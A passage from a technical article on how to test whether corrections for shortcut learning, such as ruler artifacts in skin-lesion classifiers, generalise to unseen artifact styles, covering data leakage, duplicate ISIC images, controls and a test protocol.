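| Brightness (generated) | Symmetric | 1.8 | 37.3 | 53.6 |
| Brightness (generated) | Asymmetric | 12.0 | 63.0 | 81.0 |
| Watermark (generated) | Symmetric | 7.3 | 27.6 | 32.6 |
| Watermark (generated) | Asymmetric | 1.0 | 14.3 | 65.4 |
| Gender (natural) | Symmetric | 38.2 | 38.8 | 55.8 |
| Gender (natural) | Asymmetric | 40.6 | 55.8 | 66.1 |
| Hospital colour (natural) | Symmetric | 9.2 | 62.6 | 68.7 |
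| Hospital colour (natural) | Asymmetric | 42.1 | 65.3 | 54.9 |
| Follicle size (natural) | Original | 48.1 | 66.7 | 66.7 |

Both methods raised the worst-group score in every row, including those with natural artifacts. The strongest natural result is on the symmetric hospital data, where P-ClArC raised the worst-group score from 9.2% to 62.6%. Each group in that test has 1,700 pictures, so chance is not a plausible explanation. At the other extreme, the gender score rose from 38.2% to 38.8%, a difference of one photograph, because the smallest group has only 165. The follicle scores are consistent with worst groups of 24 or 27 pictures, so the improvement there may come from as few as five pictures.

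Average scores over the four groups rose less for natural features than for generated ones. P-ClArC raised them by a mean of 16 points for the generated features and 6 for the natural ones, and RR-ClArC by 23 and 7. The networks trained on natural features mostly started from a better score and had less to gain, so the smaller gains don't necessarily mean that natural features are harder to correct. On the symmetric hospital data, where scores started about as low as on the generated sets, P-ClArC gained 17 points and RR-ClArC 26. On the asymmetric hospital data, RR-ClArC improved the worst group but slightly lowered the average, from 75.4% to 75.1%.

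These results show that a correction fitted on natural exemplars can work on other natural pictures. They don't show that it works on a new style, since the test slides came from the same two hospitals as the exemplars. None of the natural features is an object in the frame, such as a ruler. Delzer and Bender also fine-tuned the network for up to 100 epochs after inserting the P-ClArC projection, whereas Bareeva and colleagues only projected, so some of the improvement may come from the extra training. Except for the follicles, Delzer and Bender chose the settings using only two validation pictures in each scarce group.

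The benefit depended heavily on good labels. The researchers repeated the corrections with labels from clustering the network's relevance scores. On the asymmetric hospital data, the worst group then scored 32.2% after P-ClArC, below the uncorrected network's 42.1%. They could see the harm because they still had the true labels for scoring. A developer who also used the clusters to label the test pictures might have missed it.

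### Natural photographs chosen with the fitted direction

A natural subset can leak too, through the way a developer finds its photographs. To find unlabelled artifacts, Pahde and colleagues rank photographs for a person to check by their resemblance to the artifact direction, using the score

s = vᵀa(x).

They propose this to save labelling work, not to build a test set. But if a developer uses a correction's own direction to find the photographs she tests it on, she selects the artifacts that the direction detects, which are the ones the correction removes best.

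The white plastic and steel rulers from the three-axis example illustrate the size of the problem. The direction fitted on the plastic ruler gives that ruler a score of √5, or 2.24, and the steel ruler a score of 0.45. Suppose a collection has 100 photographs with each ruler and 1,800 without one, and other differences between photographs spread the scores in each group with a standard deviation of 0.5. The developer inspects every photograph that scores above 1.35. She finds about 96 with plastic rulers, 4 with steel rulers and 6 with no ruler, and discards those without a ruler.

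P-ClArC removes 100% of the plastic ruler's effect and 20% of the steel ruler's, so the true average over the 200 rulers is 60%. The average over the 100 photographs she found is about 97%. She made no mistakes in her inspection, and every photograph was natural and had not been used for the correction. The estimate is too high because she never saw 96 of the steel rulers.

Pahde and colleagues refit the direction after each round, which should help, but perhaps not much. If the developer refits on her 100 confirmed photographs, the steel ruler's score rises only from 0.45 to 0.54. At the same cut-off, the next round would find one or two more. Pahde and colleagues also recommend searching with a linear classifier's weights and correcting with the pattern CAV. This weakens the leak, but both vectors are still derived from the same exemplars.

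Published retrieval scores don't rule the problem out. Pahde and colleagues found that a direction ranks known rulers very well, but they had to judge this with existing labels. If the annotators missed an unusual ruler, its photograph counts as clean, and ranking it low counts as correct. Some known artifacts are also hard to find. For pacemakers in chest X-rays, average precision, which is 1 when every X-ray with a pacemaker ranks above every X-ray without one, was 0.87 at the best VGG-16 layer, but 0.16 at the earliest layer tried and 0.47 in a vision transformer.

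Bareeva and colleagues' natural test set may have a mild form of this bias. They don't say whether it included the photographs whose heatmaps they had discarded for highlighting the wrong area. If they left those photographs out, the set over-represents artifacts that the direction could locate.

The trap sets depend on a detector as well. Bissoto and co-authors annotated ISIC 2018 and Derm7pt by hand, but for the larger ISIC 2019 they used classifiers trained on the 2018 annotations. Those labels defined both the GroupDRO groups and the trap test, so a style of ruler that the classifiers missed would count as absent in both. A developer can estimate how many artifacts a detector missed by checking a random sample of the photographs it did not flag. In the example with 96 missed steel rulers, a sample of 200 would contain about ten.

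## What can explain a gap between the same-template result and the others?

A correction that works on its own template but does worse on a new ruler, or on natural photographs, may have fitted the template. There are at least five other explanations. The new ruler may have had little effect even before the correction, or it may confuse the network because it is unfamiliar. The pasted object may cover part of the lesion. The correction may have damaged valid features, or the network may have started relying on another cue. A developer can test each explanation by measuring something it predicts.

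To find out whether the correction is specific to the template it was fitted on, she can swap the rulers. Suppose a correction fitted on a white plastic ruler removes 90% of that ruler's effect and 30% of a steel ruler's. She then fits a second correction on the steel ruler and tests it on both. If the second correction works well on the steel ruler and badly on the plastic one, the gap depends on which ruler was used for fitting. If both corrections work worse on the steel ruler, something about that ruler is responsible. She must also choose the settings for each correction without using the other ruler, since tuning on it can leak its style into the correction.

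### A baseline for every style

Like the watermarks in ImageNet-W, rulers can differ widely in their effect on an uncorrected network. Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021), in *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, tested a commercial melanoma classifier on 107 moles and 23 melanomas, using the same photographs without a scale bar and with bars from six manufacturers digitally added. Without a bar, the classifier recognised 87.9% of the moles as benign. Four of the bars reduced this to between 0% and 43.9%, and the researchers report no such fall for the other two. A developer who held out one of those two for testing would have had little effect to correct.

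A percentage alone hides this difference. Suppose that, on 1,000 photographs, pasting in the plastic ruler costs 40 points of accuracy before correction and 20 after. The steel ruler costs 2 points before and 1 after. The share of effect removed is the same:

1 − 20/40 = 1 − 1/2 = 50%.

But the plastic ruler still causes 200 errors and the steel ruler only 10. The steel ruler's percentage is also much less certain. Even if the rulers never turn a wrong answer into a right one, the 95% confidence interval is about 28% to 72% for the steel ruler and 45% to 55% for the plastic one. The developer should therefore report the number of photographs along with each style's effect before and after correction.

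Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, avoid very small baselines by keeping only pictures where removing a cue lowers the network's score for its predicted class by more than a set threshold. This makes the percentages steadier, but it may exclude most of the pictures for a weak style, so a developer who copies the rule should report how many pictures remain for each style.

### Telling reliance from novelty

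A network may also do badly with a new ruler because it has never seen a similar one. *When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Hidayat, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, offers a way to distinguish this unfamiliarity from reliance on a shortcut. Hidayat placed black silhouettes of handwritten digits on small photographs. Each digit had its own set of backgrounds, so in training the background alone was enough to identify the digit.

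Hidayat then ran two tests. One kept the familiar backgrounds but shuffled which digit each set went with, so a network relying on the background would give the wrong digit. The other removed the shortcut by using new backgrounds, but these were also unfamiliar to the network. The remedy under study was an ensemble, which averages the predictions of several networks trained from different random starting points. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

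| Backgrounds per digit | Test | One network | Eight networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Familiar, shuffled | 37.5 | 42.1 |
| 4 | Unseen | 45.7 | 67.6 |
| 8 | Familiar, shuffled | 71.3 | 88.4 |

With four backgrounds per digit, the ensemble raised accuracy by 21.9 points on unseen backgrounds but by only 4.6 on shuffled ones. It probably got better at recognizing digits on unfamiliar backgrounds while still relying on the familiar ones. The unseen test alone would have suggested that the ensemble had largely solved the problem, so a test on unseen exemplars can make a remedy look too good as well as too bad. Unreadable digits don't explain the errors, because a network trained on the digits without backgrounds reached about 94%.

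Hidayat also counted how often the predicted digit was the one paired with the background in training. With eight backgrounds per digit, this background-follow rate fell from 26.9% for one network to 16.3% for the ensemble. The ensemble's accuracy and follow rate add up to 104.7%, so some shuffled backgrounds must still have matched their digit. If the shuffle was random, one digit in ten would keep its own backgrounds on average, and a network that ignored the background would have a follow rate of about 10%. The excess over that level fell from about 17 points to 6, a proportionally larger drop than in the raw rate.

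The thesis is limited because the background predicted the label perfectly in training, which real artifacts seldom do, and because the ensemble helped much less with a different training loss. But the same design can be used with rulers. The developer can paste rulers of a familiar make beside moles and count how many moles the network now classifies as melanoma. If the rulers are a new make, errors mainly towards melanoma suggest that the network is using the ruler as a shortcut, while errors in both directions suggest that the problem is the ruler's unfamiliar appearance.

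In the scale-bar study by Winkler and colleagues, the classifier raised many more false alarms with scale bars in the image but did not miss significantly more melanomas. That fits a shortcut from scale bars to melanoma, though a network might also classify anything unfamiliar as melanoma. Pasting in an unrelated object of the same size, such as a key, would help distinguish the two explanations. If the key causes as many false alarms as the scale bar, unfamiliarity is enough to explain them.

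### Covered lesions and damaged features

Pasting a plain strip of the ruler's size in the same position shows how much of the effect comes from covering the lesion. Santurkar and colleagues used blank paper this way in their test with handwritten notes. Suppose a ruler lowers performance by 12 points before correction and 7 after, while a plain strip lowers it by 5 points both times. Correction has removed 42% of the ruler's total effect. If the effects of covering and appearance add up, the part due to the ruler's appearance has fallen from 7 points to 2, a reduction of 71%. Covering can also cause a gap between results on pasted and natural photographs, because a clinician usually lays the ruler beside the lesion, while a randomly placed one may land on top of it.

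Accuracy on clean images usually reveals damage to valid features, but it can miss the damage when the correction is applied only to some images. In the green-box experiment by Bareeva and colleagues, P-ClArC made ResNet-18 mistake one species of bird for the other. A version that applied the correction only when a detector found the box scored 97.6% on clean images and 97.0% on images with the box. The damage could remain despite these scores, because the correction now left most clean images alone and every test image with the box showed the species that P-ClArC favoured. Checking for it would require adding the box to images of both species.

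### A move to another cue

A network that stops using rulers may rely more on dark corners or ink. It would then pass a test with rulers pasted into otherwise clean photographs but fail on natural photographs, which often contain several artifacts. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, measured this kind of shift from one cue to another with composite pictures of cars. The background and an object beside the car each matched the type of car in 95% of the training pictures. An unusual background lowered an ordinary network's accuracy by 14.6 points, and an unusual object lowered it by 11.3.

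The researchers then applied GroupDRO, which concentrates on the worst-scoring group, using labels for the background only. The loss from an unusual background shrank to 4.2 points, but the loss from an unusual object grew to 26.9. With labels for both cues, the losses were 10.9 and 3.6 points respectively. This agrees with Alavi's finding that covering only some shortcuts can strengthen the rest. *MiMu* (2025), a study of several shortcuts at once, reports a similar interaction, in which adding a watermark shortcut to the training pictures made a network rely less on the background.

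The developer can detect a classifier's shift to another known cue by measuring its reliance on every known artifact before and after each correction. Pahde and colleagues did this when they corrected VGG-16 for skin markings, band-aids and rulers in turn. The final correction, for rulers, reduced their relevance from 16.8% to 8.5%, but the relevance of skin markings rose from 12.8% to 14.6%. Accuracy on images with pasted skin markings hardly changed, so the rise seems harmless. This check can't detect a shift to a cue that nobody has identified.

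### Reading the results together

The table shows which conclusions different combinations of results support when the correction has removed most of its own template's effect. In the natural photographs, the artifact appears with the opposite of its usual label.

| Held-out style | Natural photographs | Clean images | What the pattern supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large effect before, small after | Better | Unchanged | The correction carries over to the styles tested |
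| Large effect before and after | Little change | Unchanged | The correction fitted the template |
| Small effect before and after | Better or unclear | Unchanged | No conclusion about new styles; test one with a larger effect |
| Large effect after, but a plain strip or a key does as much harm | Better | Unchanged | Covering or unfamiliarity |
| Small effect after | Worse | Worse | Damage to valid features |
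| Small effect after | Little change or worse | Unchanged | Reliance on another cue |

Several explanations can hold at once, as they may for P-ClArC's results on reflections in VGG-16.

### Bringing a shortcut back

A correction can do well on all these tests and still leave a weakened shortcut in the network. Wang and Lu measured how far a corrected network's prediction lies from its prediction without the cue, as a fraction of the original distance. They used Waterbirds, a benchmark in which land birds and water birds mostly appear on matching backgrounds. Three corrections reached 88% to 91% accuracy on the worst group, but 0.61 to 0.68 of the distance remained. An ordinary network should score 1 by definition but scored 0.89, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the exact values.

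Lu and Ji (2026) introduced the Association Restoration Test, which checks whether such a remainder can bring back the old behaviour. It uses the activations h just before the network's final layer and needs pictures labelled for both the class and the misleading feature.

1. Within each class, subtract the average activation without the feature from the average with it, and scale the result to length one. This gives a direction u. Lu and Ji first remove half of whatever points along the difference between the classes, so that u represents the feature more than the label.
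2. Drop the direction if the two groups overlap too much along it, or if either group has fewer than 20 pictures.
3. In separate test pictures, amplify what lies along the direction: h′ = h + β u uᵀ(h − μ), where μ is the average activation of the class. With β = 2, each picture's distance from the average along u triples.
4. Pass h′ through the original final layer.

If the final layer no longer uses the direction, tripling it has no effect. Lu and Ji tested this on Waterbirds and on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits in which blond hair correlates with gender. They measured how much worst-group accuracy fell and how much shortcut errors rose. A shortcut error is a mistake that follows the misleading feature when it disagrees with the picture's label. The first column for each dataset is in per cent and the others are in points.

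| Training or correction | Waterbirds: worst group before | Fall | Rise in shortcut errors | CelebA: worst group before | Fall | Rise in shortcut errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 11.8 | 7.3 | 35.9 | 36.7 | 22.8 | 17.2 |
| Retraining on balanced groups | 50.3 | 3.0 | −7.0 | 80.6 | 2.7 | 9.8 |
| GroupDRO | 64.0 | 8.7 | 17.6 | 82.6 | 23.7 | 12.3 |
| A-NegGrad+ | 38.9 | 28.2 | 37.0 | 81.8 | 35.7 | 19.0 |
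| A-SSD | 36.8 | 20.1 | 42.6 | 81.1 | 47.8 | 21.4 |

A-NegGrad+ and A-SSD adapt methods for making a network forget part of its training. On CelebA, A-SSD and balanced retraining score about the same before amplification, at 81.1% and 80.6%. Amplification then lowers A-SSD's score by 47.8 points and balanced retraining's by 2.7. The effect depends on which directions are amplified. Amplifying random directions lowered the worst-group score by 0.1 points or less on average, while amplifying the real ones lowered it by 16.5 points on Waterbirds and 32.2 on CelebA.

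There are two reasons for caution. First, when Lu and Ji removed everything along the difference between the classes, instead of half of it, the average fall on CelebA shrank to 1.9 points. Much of the effect therefore comes from a part of the direction that also separates the labels. Second, some of the published figures conflict. With two classes, every error on a picture whose feature and label disagree is a shortcut error, so worst-group accuracy and the shortcut error rate can't add up to more than 100%. For DFR, which retrains only the final layer on balanced data, the Waterbirds figures after amplification are 72.1% and 55.4%, which can't both be right. Balanced retraining on CelebA exceeds the limit by 3 points. The contrast with A-SSD is much larger than that 3-point excess.

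A held-out style test measures the effect of particular rulers at their ordinary strength. The restoration test can show whether the network would still respond to a stronger signal, and it needs no new cut-outs, but it can only amplify styles that appear in its labelled pictures. In the three-axis example, it would miss the steel ruler, just as repeated projection does. If its labelled pictures included steel rulers, amplification could raise their remaining effect on the score from 1.6 to 4.8. It is therefore best to use both tests and include the held-out styles in the restoration test's labelled pictures.

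The restoration test can also leak. Lu and Ji retrained the final layer of the A-NegGrad+ network on amplified activations, and amplification then no longer raised shortcut errors on Waterbirds. They used the same kind of amplification to correct the network and to test it, so this result doesn't show how the network would respond to a different kind.

### When reuse is acceptable

Reusing a template is reasonable when the artifact has only one form, such as a timestamp that a hospital's scanner prints in the same corner of every picture. A test with that stamp supports the claim that the network no longer relies on this scanner's stamp in pictures of this kind. The developer should first check stored pictures to make sure the font, size and position are fixed. The digits change with the date, so she should use different dates for the correction and the test. If a software update changes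 the stamp, she would need to run a new test.

Reuse is also acceptable for checking that a method works at all. A developer who inserts an artifact knows which pictures contain it, where it is and how often it appears with each label. A successful test supports the claim that the method can reduce that network's reliance on that artifact. Pahde and colleagues did this by inserting the words "Clever Hans". On test images containing them, RRR raised ResNet-18's accuracy from 35.6% to 75.7%, although it helped VGG-16 much less. In EfficientNet-B0, A-ClArC raised accuracy from 30.2% to 79.4%, while artifact relevance rose slightly, from 63.9% to 65.6%. Since the inserted words were the same throughout, differences between exemplars can't explain why accuracy rose without a fall in artifact relevance.

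An inserted artifact may be easier to correct than a natural one. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) also uses pictures in which the researchers control the object and the shortcut separately, so they can measure reliance on each directly. Its results suggest that reliance on the shortcut is easiest to reduce when the shortcut can be isolated from the object. A timestamp in a corner is much easier to isolate than a reflection across a lesion, so a method that removes the timestamp may still fail on the reflection.

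## What makes test exemplars independent, and how should they be divided?

To support a claim that a network ignores rulers in general, a developer needs test exemplars that are independent of the ones used in the correction. Independence depends on where an exemplar came from, so the developer can't establish it just by looking at the exemplars. Test exemplars are fully independent if they differ from the fitting and tuning exemplars in source photograph, artifact style, pasting procedure, and the tool that found or masked the artifact. These four conditions exclude every kind of overlap ranked earlier, from identical pixels to a shared selection tool.

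Few tests will meet all four conditions, and not every claim needs them.

| Claim | What must differ | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The network ignores this scanner's timestamp | Source photograph | Copies of one photograph under several names |
| The network ignores rulers | Source photograph and style | Image collections may not record a ruler's maker |
| The network ignores rulers in clinical photographs | Also the pasting procedure, ideally with no pasting at all | Few natural photographs show a ruler beside the "wrong" diagnosis |
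| A correction that uses masks works better than one that doesn't | Also the masking tool | Research groups reuse one another's labels |

Style matters most for a general claim about rulers. In the three-axis example, a thousand new photographs of the white plastic ruler would still give a score of 100%.

Using the same labelling tool for correction and testing can make test exemplars less independent, and this is easy to overlook. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*. They used an image generator to change one clinical feature of a lesion, such as its pigmentation, and checked whether a classifier's melanoma score moved. To test the method, they trained 16 control classifiers to detect one known feature each, and the method identified the right feature in all of them. But the same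 labelling network had supplied the labels for both the generator and the controls, so a mistake in those labels could have made the two agree.

The researchers therefore built new controls with labels from a second network. The method identified the right feature in all 12 controls, which covered three of the original four features. For the fourth, the second network's labels gave only 37 training pairs, fewer than the 50 the researchers had required in advance. The second network also exposed errors that the first could not. Groups of images that one network rated as nearly equal on every other feature differed by up to 0.90 standard deviations when the other network rated them. Both networks were trained on the same collection of images, so they may still share some mistakes.

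### Duplicate photographs in the ISIC collections

A developer who divides photographs by file name may put copies of the same photograph on both sides of the split. Cassidy, Kendrick and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of the ISIC image datasets*, compared the collections released from 2016 to 2020 and counted 13,976 identical image files across the training and test sets. One photograph appears under different names in the 2017 training and test sets. Of 35 papers that had used the collections, only five mentioned removing duplicates.

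Most of these copies come from overlap between years. The 2018 training set is a collection called HAM10000, and all 10,015 of its photographs reappear in later releases. Within the 2019 training set, Cassidy and colleagues found only 50 identical files among 25,331. Exact copies are therefore a serious problem for a developer who fits a correction on one year's photographs and tests it on another's, but a small one for the studies that used ISIC 2019 alone. According to *A patient-centric dataset of images and metadata for identifying melanomas*, which describes the 2020 release, a clerical error added 425 pixel-for-pixel duplicates to that release. The dataset's creators left them in to match the version used in a competition, and published a list of them.

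*An interpretable imbalanced semi-supervised deep learning framework for improving differential diagnosis* (2022) reports that average accuracy fell from 97.90% to 94.07% after 11,542 duplicate training images and 78 duplicate test images were removed from the 2018 to 2020 collections. The error rate nearly tripled, although some of the increase may come from the smaller training set and the altered test set.

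Comparing files misses copies that someone has resized or saved again. *Early-Stage Melanoma Benchmark Dataset* reports that matching identification numbers revealed 146 photographs that were also in the ISIC collections. Software that compares a short summary of each picture's visual pattern found another 33, almost a fifth of the total, and a person checked every match. But when Cassidy and colleagues ran four similarity measures for 72 hours each on random selections of training images, they got only false matches.

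Different photographs of one lesion are a larger problem for ISIC 2019. Cassidy and colleagues report that 23,247 of its photographs are labeled with 11,848 distinct lesion numbers, or about two photographs per lesion. Suppose a developer randomly assigns 80% of the files to training. If a lesion has two photographs and one is in the test part, there is an 80% chance that the other is in the training part. Photographs from the same visit may well show the same ruler or band-aid, so a band-aid she cuts from the test part as a new exemplar could be one she already used in the correction.

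*Investigating the Quality of DermaMNIST and Fitzpatrick17k Dermatological Image Datasets* (Abhishek, Jain and Hamarneh, 2024) reports that 641 lesions in DermaMNIST, a version of HAM10000 with very small images, had photographs in both the training and test sets. Lesion numbers did not reveal every case. When the researchers inspected the most similar pairs of photographs, they found 18 pairs that showed the same lesion under two numbers. Seven of those pairs had one photograph in the training set and the other outside it.

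A developer should therefore keep all photographs of one patient together, then look for exact copies, and then have a person check the most similar remaining pairs. Patient numbers aren't always available. *Initialization and Stopping Tolerance in CPU Dermoscopic Segmentation* (2026) compared the pixels of 100 development images and 600 test images from a copy of ISIC 2017. The two sets shared no exact duplicates, but without patient numbers the researchers could not rule out photographs of the same person in both sets. *Towards Reliable Dermatology Evaluation Benchmarks* already provides cleaned file lists for six smaller datasets, and dermatologists confirmed the near-duplicates. The six include PH2, Derm7pt and PAD-UFES-20, which Bissoto and co-authors used as outside tests.

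None of these searches will find the same ruler beside two different patients' lesions. To find those cases, the developer needs to know which clinic or instrument each photograph came from. The ISIC organisers told Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei that a picture's dimensions are a good guide to the instrument. Dividing photographs by their dimensions would probably keep many built-in scales from appearing in both sets, though a clinic could use the same loose ruler with two cameras. In Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei's training data, eight sizes covered 98% of the photographs, so finding 12 separate sources within ISIC could be difficult.

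### New photographs and hand-cut artifacts

Photographing the same lesions with and without real artifacts gives the cleanest comparison, but it requires patients, permission and a confirmed diagnosis for each lesion. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei obtained such a set from Heidelberg University, covering 130 lesions with and without surgical markings. The Heidelberg researchers confirmed that the set did not overlap with the ISIC training data. They had not released their test set with rulers, so Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei pasted rulers onto the unmarked photographs. They cite earlier work that found no significant difference between pasted and real rulers, which is reassuring but does not prove the two are equivalent.

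The researchers had corrected their networks with natural ISIC photographs, which they labelled or checked by hand. The table gives the AUC on each set. The share of effect removed compares each method's fall in AUC with the uncorrected network's fall.

| Correction | Plain → marked | Effect removed | Plain → ruler | Effect removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.990 → 0.902 | | 0.999 → 0.831 | |
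| Learning Not to Learn | 0.991 → 0.957 | 61% | 0.997 → 0.874 | 27% |
| Turning a Blind Eye | 0.998 → 0.917 | 8% | 0.992 → 0.938 | 68% |
| Combination of the two | 0.998 → 0.949 | 44% | 0.999 → 0.958 | 76% |

All three methods worked to some extent on another hospital's photographs, without sharing a template or a masking tool with the test. This is good evidence that a correction can work on independent exemplars. However, the researchers had strengthened the shortcuts by deleting benign training images that showed the artifact and copying malignant ones up to 20 times, so the methods might work differently on weaker, natural shortcuts. They also don't say how the pasted rulers compared with the ISIC rulers, so the two sets may have been of similar makes.

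Pairs may be easier to get from existing photographs. HAM10000 has 1,956 lesions with more than one photograph, and Abhishek and colleagues note that rulers and gel bubbles account for some of the differences between photographs of the same lesion. Where a ruler appears in only one of them, the developer has a natural pair with no pasted edge, although the zoom or angle may differ too. She would have to keep those lesions out of the training data.

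Cutting rulers out of another hospital's photographs by hand takes less work than taking new photographs. *OASIS* (Sizikova, Saharkhiz and colleagues, 2026) describes how Katsch, Rinner and Tschandl did this in 2022 with rulers, bubbles and ink, using Photoshop. Outlines drawn by hand don't repeat the errors of an automatic mask, but pasting can still leave edges and mismatched lighting. The developer also has to check where the other hospital's photographs have been published. For example, a ruler cut from HAM10000 is not new to a network trained on ISIC 2019, which includes HAM10000.

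### Simulated artifacts

A simulator can produce any number of artifacts with known positions. OASIS, which Sizikova and colleagues developed at the US Food and Drug Administration, simulates rulers, colour calibration charts, dark frames, hair and blood vessels. It builds a three-dimensional model of skin with a lesion, adds the artifact and then renders the image, so a ruler receives the same light as the skin and has no pasted edge. For each image with an artifact, it can also produce an exact mask and a matching image without the artifact. The researchers made 48,642 images, which took about two minutes each.

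They tested whether these images could replace scarce patient photographs when training a network to outline lesions. Starting from 1,815 patient photographs in ISIC 2018, they removed some of those with a given artifact and substituted simulated ones. They trained each network five times and tested it only on patient photographs, of which there were 520. When patient photographs were scarce, the simulated images improved the outlines on darker skin but had no significant effect on lighter skin. For hair and rulers, adding simulated images helped on darker skin more than putting the patient photographs back. The researchers suggest that the simulated images helped more because their outlines are more reliable.

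These results do not show that simulated rulers can remove a diagnostic shortcut. Outlining a lesion is a different task from diagnosing it, and the researchers did not test diagnosis, because a simulated lesion has no biopsy to confirm what it is.

Another experiment by Sizikova and colleagues suggests that rulers are harder to simulate than hair. They used the simulated pairs to train an image-editing model to remove artifacts, then applied it to patient photographs. In their examples, it removed hair, frames and blood vessels well but did poorly on rulers and calibration charts, presumably because the simulated ones differ too much from real ones. The simulated rulers are simple sets of rectangular marks, so a developer who wanted 12 makes of ruler would have to design them herself. It would be better to fit a correction on simulated rulers and test it on real ones than the reverse, since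 a correction that succeeds on simulated rulers may not work on real ones.

In a related approach, *GraphDerm* (2025) uses synthesized skin images with custom-designed rulers and millimetre markers embedded in them. Drawing rulers is probably the easiest way to get many styles, but the drawn rulers may not cover the variety found in clinics.

### Generated images and directions from text

An image generator trained on photographs can produce more realistic variety than a simulator, but it is harder to control. If it adds a ruler and also darkens the lesion, the developer can't tell which change altered the diagnosis. When Rahman and colleagues raised their generator's pigmentation setting, blue-white veil, another sign that dermatologists look for, increased by 7.2 standard deviations, more than twice as much as the pigmentation itself. Before they adjusted the generator, about 80% of its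 images of typical melanomas and benign lesions also had average colours outside the range that covers 99% of real photographs.

Generated rulers may also be copies, because a generator trained on ISIC photographs could reproduce the rulers used to fit the correction. Rahman and colleagues checked for copying by measuring how close each generated melanoma was to its nearest real training image, and found none suspiciously close. A developer would need to repeat this check on the rulers alone, because a copied ruler could go unnoticed in an image whose lesion is new.

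A developer can derive an artifact direction from text, without any pictures of the artifact. Models such as CLIP represent pictures and sentences in one shared space, so the developer can subtract the vector for "a mole" from the vector for "a mole beside a ruler" and use the result as the artifact direction. This method has no template to leak, so any photograph of a ruler can serve as a test. But the direction belongs to CLIP's space, and to use it in VGG-16 the developer would have to fit a translation between the two networks on images. The word "ruler" may also match a wooden school ruler better than the fine scale inside a dermatoscope. Text could be more useful for finding natural test photographs, since a text search doesn't depend on the fitted direction. Rahman and colleagues mention MONET, a model built for such work that scores skin images for clinical concepts.

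### A protocol for rulers

The following steps give a developer an independent test of a correction for rulers.

1. Collect 12 styles of ruler from 12 separate sources, and record the source photograph, clinic, maker and masking method for each.
2. Assign six styles to fitting, two to tuning and four to testing, at random. If two styles have almost the same effect on the network's activations, which Minimal Sample Distance can measure, keep them in the same group.
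3. Fit the correction on the six styles, and use the two tuning styles to choose the layer, the penalty strength and any other setting.
4. Freeze the correction and the analysis before opening the test styles. A colleague can hold the test images until then.
5. Choose 200 clean photographs of different moles, from patients who are not in the training data, that the uncorrected network classifies correctly. Paste each test ruler beside all 200 moles.
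6. Paste the six fitted rulers beside the same moles to get the same-template score.
7. Assemble a natural subset by having people search a random sample of photographs for rulers without using the fitted direction. Score moles and melanomas separately.

Moles suit step 5 because this network associates rulers with melanoma. A separate set of melanomas should show whether the correction makes the network miss cancers. The natural subset takes the most labour to collect. If 5% of photographs contain a ruler, people must look through about 2,000 photographs to find 100 with rulers.

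Freezing is more useful when a developer can prove that nothing changed afterward. Before Rahman and colleagues computed any labels with their second network, they recorded the rule for passing or failing together with a digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone edits the text. A developer can likewise record a fingerprint of the file that contains her corrected network. If she revises the correction after a poor result, the four test styles become tuning styles, and she needs new ones for the next test.

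If the developer fitted the correction on pasted rulers, she should also test it with a different blending method. If she changed the rulers and the method together, she couldn't tell which caused a low score, so she should paste both the fitted and the test rulers with both methods. Suppose the correction restores 90% of the lost predictions for fitted rulers with the old method and 80% with the new one, but only 45% and 40% for the test rulers. Most of the drop from 90% to 40% then comes from the rulers, and a smaller part from the blending.

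### Two controls

Any change to a network will alter some borderline predictions, and a few mistakes will disappear by luck. The developer can measure this effect by applying the same correction along a random direction. For P-ClArC, a random vector is too weak a control. In a layer with 512 neurons, its average squared cosine with the ruler's shift is 1/512, so the correction would usually remove almost nothing. For a stricter control, the developer can shuffle the "ruler" and "no ruler" labels on the fitting images and fit a direction in the usual way. This direction tends to follow the ways the photographs vary most, so removing it is more likely to disturb the predictions. If shuffled directions restore 15% of the lost predictions and the real one restores 45%, roughly 30 points are due to the information about rulers in the real direction.

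One shuffled control is not enough. Rahman and colleagues trained a classifier on shuffled melanoma labels and required its response to stay below a quarter of the typical response from real classifiers. The first one passed, but they then trained 17 more, and only 11 of the 18 would have passed. Each takes little compute to fit, so a developer could train 20 and report the range of their responses.

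The second control is a pasted object of the ruler's size, such as the key suggested earlier as a test for unfamiliarity. It can also show what the correction removed. If the correction restores about as many of the predictions lost when the key is pasted in as of those lost when the rulers are, it may have made the network less sensitive to pasted objects in general. Testing on the natural subset would then show whether that helps with real rulers.

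### When there are only a few styles

A developer with only six styles can test each one in turn, because she has too few to reserve four for testing. In each round she fits on four styles, tunes on a fifth and tests on the sixth, until every style has been the test style once. She has to choose the settings afresh in each round, so that no style influences the settings used to test it. The scale bars from six manufacturers that Winkler and colleagues used would suit this design.

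The rotation produces six different corrections, so the average score describes the method rather than the network she will use. A final correction fitted on all six styles will probably do a little better. The rotation can also be slow, because trying the 22 penalty strengths that Dreyer and colleagues used for RR-ClArC would take 132 training runs. The six scores also come from overlapping sets of styles, so an interval that treats them as independent is only approximate.

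### Four rulers or 800 pictures

Suppose, for simplicity, that each of the four test rulers makes the uncorrected network misclassify all 200 moles. The correction restores the right answer for 20% of the moles with the first ruler, 35% with the second, 50% with the third and 75% with the fourth. The mean is 45%, and there are two ways to calculate its uncertainty.

The first treats the 800 pictures as independent. The standard error is

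√(0.45 × 0.55 / 800) ≈ 0.018,

and the 95% confidence interval is about 42% to 48%. The second treats the four rulers as the sample. Their results have a standard deviation of 23.5 points, and with four values the multiplier for a 95% interval is 3.18 instead of the usual 1.96. The interval is

45 ± 3.18 × 23.5 / √4,

or about 8% to 82%.

The narrow interval predicts the average for these same four rulers on more moles, so it would be the right one for a hospital that uses only those rulers in equal numbers. It does not predict the result for a fifth ruler, and even the four rulers' own results all fall outside it. A claim about rulers in general covers makes of ruler that the developer has not tested, and the only evidence of how much makes differ comes from comparing the four. The 200 pictures with the first ruler give a precise estimate of that ruler's 20%, but they don't show how much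 results vary between rulers.

More photographs therefore hardly help. The table assumes that further testing gives the same mean and the same variation between rulers.

| Test rulers | Pictures per ruler | 95% interval |
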